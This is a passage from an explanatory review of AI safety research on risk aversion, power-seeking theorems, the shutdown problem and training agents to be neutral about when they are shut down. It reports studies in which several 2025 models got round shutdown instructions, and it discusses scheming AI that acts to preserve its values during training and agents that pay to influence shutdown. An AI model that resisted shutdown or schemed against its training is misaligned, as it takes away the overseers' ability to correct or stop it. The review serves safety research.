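Such an AI must be risk-neutral about dollars. If training makes it prefer the sure $40, at least one of the conditions no longer holds. Thornley and MacAskill expect its values to change, because an AI that became irrational, or seriously mistaken about what money can buy, would do badly in the rest of its training.

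The deduction also assumes that the choice affects nothing except the number of dollars. An AI that understands its training could meet all three conditions and still take the $40, because taking the gamble would lead the training algorithm to change the AI's values. This is the problem of scheming, and Thornley and MacAskill's main answer is that an AI may learn caution before it can scheme.

Even if the AI isn't scheming, training might not change its values. It might instead learn a habit that applies only to menus of gambles, which would barely affect how well it does in the rest of its training. After Dhoot and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B, it became much more cautious about computing time but not about lives saved, which could reflect either a narrow habit or a change in values. They leave open whether such preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the model's cooperation.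 Ouyang and colleagues showed that training a model's values can change its attitude to risk, but the conjecture requires that training its attitude to risk can change its values.

Even if the conjecture is right, the AI could still have many different goals. Training would rule out a risk-neutral desire for paperclips, but not a cautious desire for paperclips or for following instructions. Thornley and MacAskill consider this an advantage because they want a safeguard that works even if the AI has the wrong goal. For the same reason, they recommend paying the AI in money or computing time rather than points. An AI could be cautious about points while remaining risk-neutral about paperclips, but it can turn money into almost anything it wants.

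### Whether maximisers seek power

Many writers expect capable agents to seek resources and power because these help with almost any goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

Suppose an agent can go through a left-hand door into a single locked room, or through a right-hand door into a hall and then into any one of three rooms. The four rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The best room is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible orders, so an agent that maximises reward goes right in three-quarters of them.

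Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for finite environments in which the agent always knows which state it is in. Suppose action A gives the agent a matching copy of the options that action B gives, plus others. Then, roughly, at least as many rearrangements of a reward function over the states favour A as favour B. The same holds for rearrangements of any probability distribution over reward functions. If the distribution treats all states alike, as it does when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same source, rearranging it changes nothing, so an optimal agent is at least as likely to take A as B. For other distributions, the result holds under most rearrangements, which may not include the actual distribution.

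Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results don't require expected utility maximisation. They also hold for other agents, provided that changing the objective can redirect the agent's choices in the right way. In the example, the tendency to go right comes from the number of rooms on each side, so an agent that always seeks the worst room also goes right under 18 of the 24 orders. An agent that picks at random between the two best rooms goes right three-quarters of the time on average.

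A maximiser, conversely, need not have this tendency. An agent might care only about which buttons it presses, not which room it reaches. It first presses one of two buttons to choose a door, then one of three others. Those three open the rooms on the right but do nothing on the left. Each door allows three sequences of presses, so rearranging the utilities among the sequences favours neither door. An agent whose utility function covers whole histories may behave like this, as the twitching robot does. To predict that a maximiser will seek power, we have to assume that it cares about outcomes that power helps bring about, and that nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit.

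In *Instrumental divergence* (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined how far rationality alone leads in this direction. Gallow found that even if an agent's desires are random, rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and give it more choices later. Gallow found no general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Money and computing power do usually give an agent more choices, but this depends on facts about the world that don't follow from rationality.

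In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Predictions of catastrophe need the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power even if this permanently disempowers humanity. The agent with constant absolute risk aversion also shows that an agent may not pursue power that would help with its goals. It always prefers more money to less, but it would take a sure $70 over a coin toss for the universe.

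Thorstad also doubts that training will produce agents so indifferent to people. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the model refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, because what models say about their values often predicts their actions poorly.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theorems to trained agents. They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut itself down or go to a state that it can revisit. Suppose shutting down has a reward of 10, and the other state has a reward of 2 per visit, worth 6 in total over repeated visits. The agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 2 and the other state is worth 30, so the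 agent avoids shutdown. The same swap turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that opposes it. The agent never encountered these states in training, so both functions fit its training equally well.

The conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown depends on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects this assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal goats will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Neural networks also learn general features, so what they learn in familiar situations affects what they do in new ones. This is a strong objection to treating all the functions as equally likely, but a network still might not extend the intended lesson to shutdown.

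### Shutdown and requests

Thornley (2024) proved a theorem about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six conditions, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and reliably causes the press if it prefers shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences.

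Thorstad objects that this condition may fail once a person has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent whose outcomes include whether it respected a request may likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful.

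Experiments with 2025 models suggest that clear requests can reduce resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. A goal of finishing the assigned task would explain the original behaviour without assuming that the models wanted to survive.

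### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). It doesn't rely on the agent respecting requests. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent: everything it observes and does until shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length but never between lives of different lengths. Here an agent "prefers" one option to another if it always chooses that option, and "lacks a preference" if it chooses between them at random.

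The agent may prefer collecting five coins in a long life to collecting four, but have no preference between either of these and collecting three coins in a short life. This lack of preference is a preferential gap, which remains however much either life is improved. An agent that was indifferent instead might resist shutdown as soon as a longer life offered an extra coin. Thornley expects POST-agents to avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

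In the real world, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, so it has to choose between lotteries. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, a POST-agent follows a rule called Neutrality+. Let u(X | l) be the expected utility of option X if the agent's life has length l. Among options that give a positive chance to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses the one with the highest

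Σ u(X | l)

where the sum is over the possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the sum. Suppose an agent can get on with its work or first spend some effort on blocking its shutdown:

| Option | Chance of running only one day | Output if it runs one day | Output if it runs two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 90% | 6 | 10 |
| Block shutdown, then work | 10% | 5 | 9 |

An agent that maximises expected output compares 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 with 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, so it blocks the shutdown. An agent that follows Neutrality+ compares 6 + 10 = 16 with 5 + 9 = 14, so it keeps working. It acts as though it were certain that it couldn't affect when it stops.

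No single utility function over lives can produce this behaviour, although Thornley describes it as maximising expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. Suppose option X gives a 90% chance of a one-day life with output 0 and a 10% chance of a two-day life with output 10. Option Y gives a 10% chance of a one-day life with output 10 and a 90% chance of a two-day life with output 0. Each scores 10. A coin toss between X and Y gives an average output of 1 for each length, so it scores only 2. The agent therefore chooses either option over a coin toss between them, which violates independence.

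One of the conditions linking the rule to safety is that, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every length and better for some. If blocking the shutdown also gave the agent more computing power, raising its output to 7 and 11, its score would be 18 and it would block the shutdown.

### Training agents to be neutral

To train such an agent, developers have to reward random choice, and in standard environments some optimal policy always involves no randomness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, solved this problem by making the agent repeat the same task without remembering its earlier attempts. If it picks a life of length l, its reward for a coin of value c is

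λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here i is the number of the current attempt, a is the number of times the agent has already picked length l, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a life of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, if λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent might pick the long life on its first two attempts. Its reward on the third is then multiplied by 0.9 if it picks the long life again, and by 1.11 if it picks the short one. Because the agent can't remember what it picked, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

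The agents moved around small grids with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers scored neutrality from 0, when the agent always chose the same length of time before shutdown, to 1, when it chose two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and to a language model.

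| Agents | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Simple agents, new reward | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Neural networks, new reward (PPO) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Neural networks, new reward (A2C) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Language model, new reward | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The simple agents were trained and tested on a single grid, while the neural networks were tested on grids they hadn't seen in training. The networks were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choice reduced overfitting. The language model's perfect usefulness is less impressive because it only had to pick from five written options that stated each coin's value.

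Thorstad points out that an agent can get a perfect score on this measure of usefulness while picking a short life half the time, even if a long life offers a hundred times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that the score differs from ordinary usefulness, but they chose it because an agent that always picks the longer life may resist shutdown. The loss of coins matters when users want the agent to keep running, although those users can leave it on.

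It is harder to predict whether an agent that picks lengths at random will also refuse to give up resources to change how likely each length is. Thornley and colleagues argue that giving up resources for this would be like deciding something by coin toss and then paying someone to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour but call the argument somewhat speculative.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a post about the later experiments, reports a direct test in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to 0 for Llama. An agent that followed Neutrality+ would never pay, so the models learned only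 part of the intended pattern. Some of the improvement may come from a general tendency to choose at random, which the training rewards.
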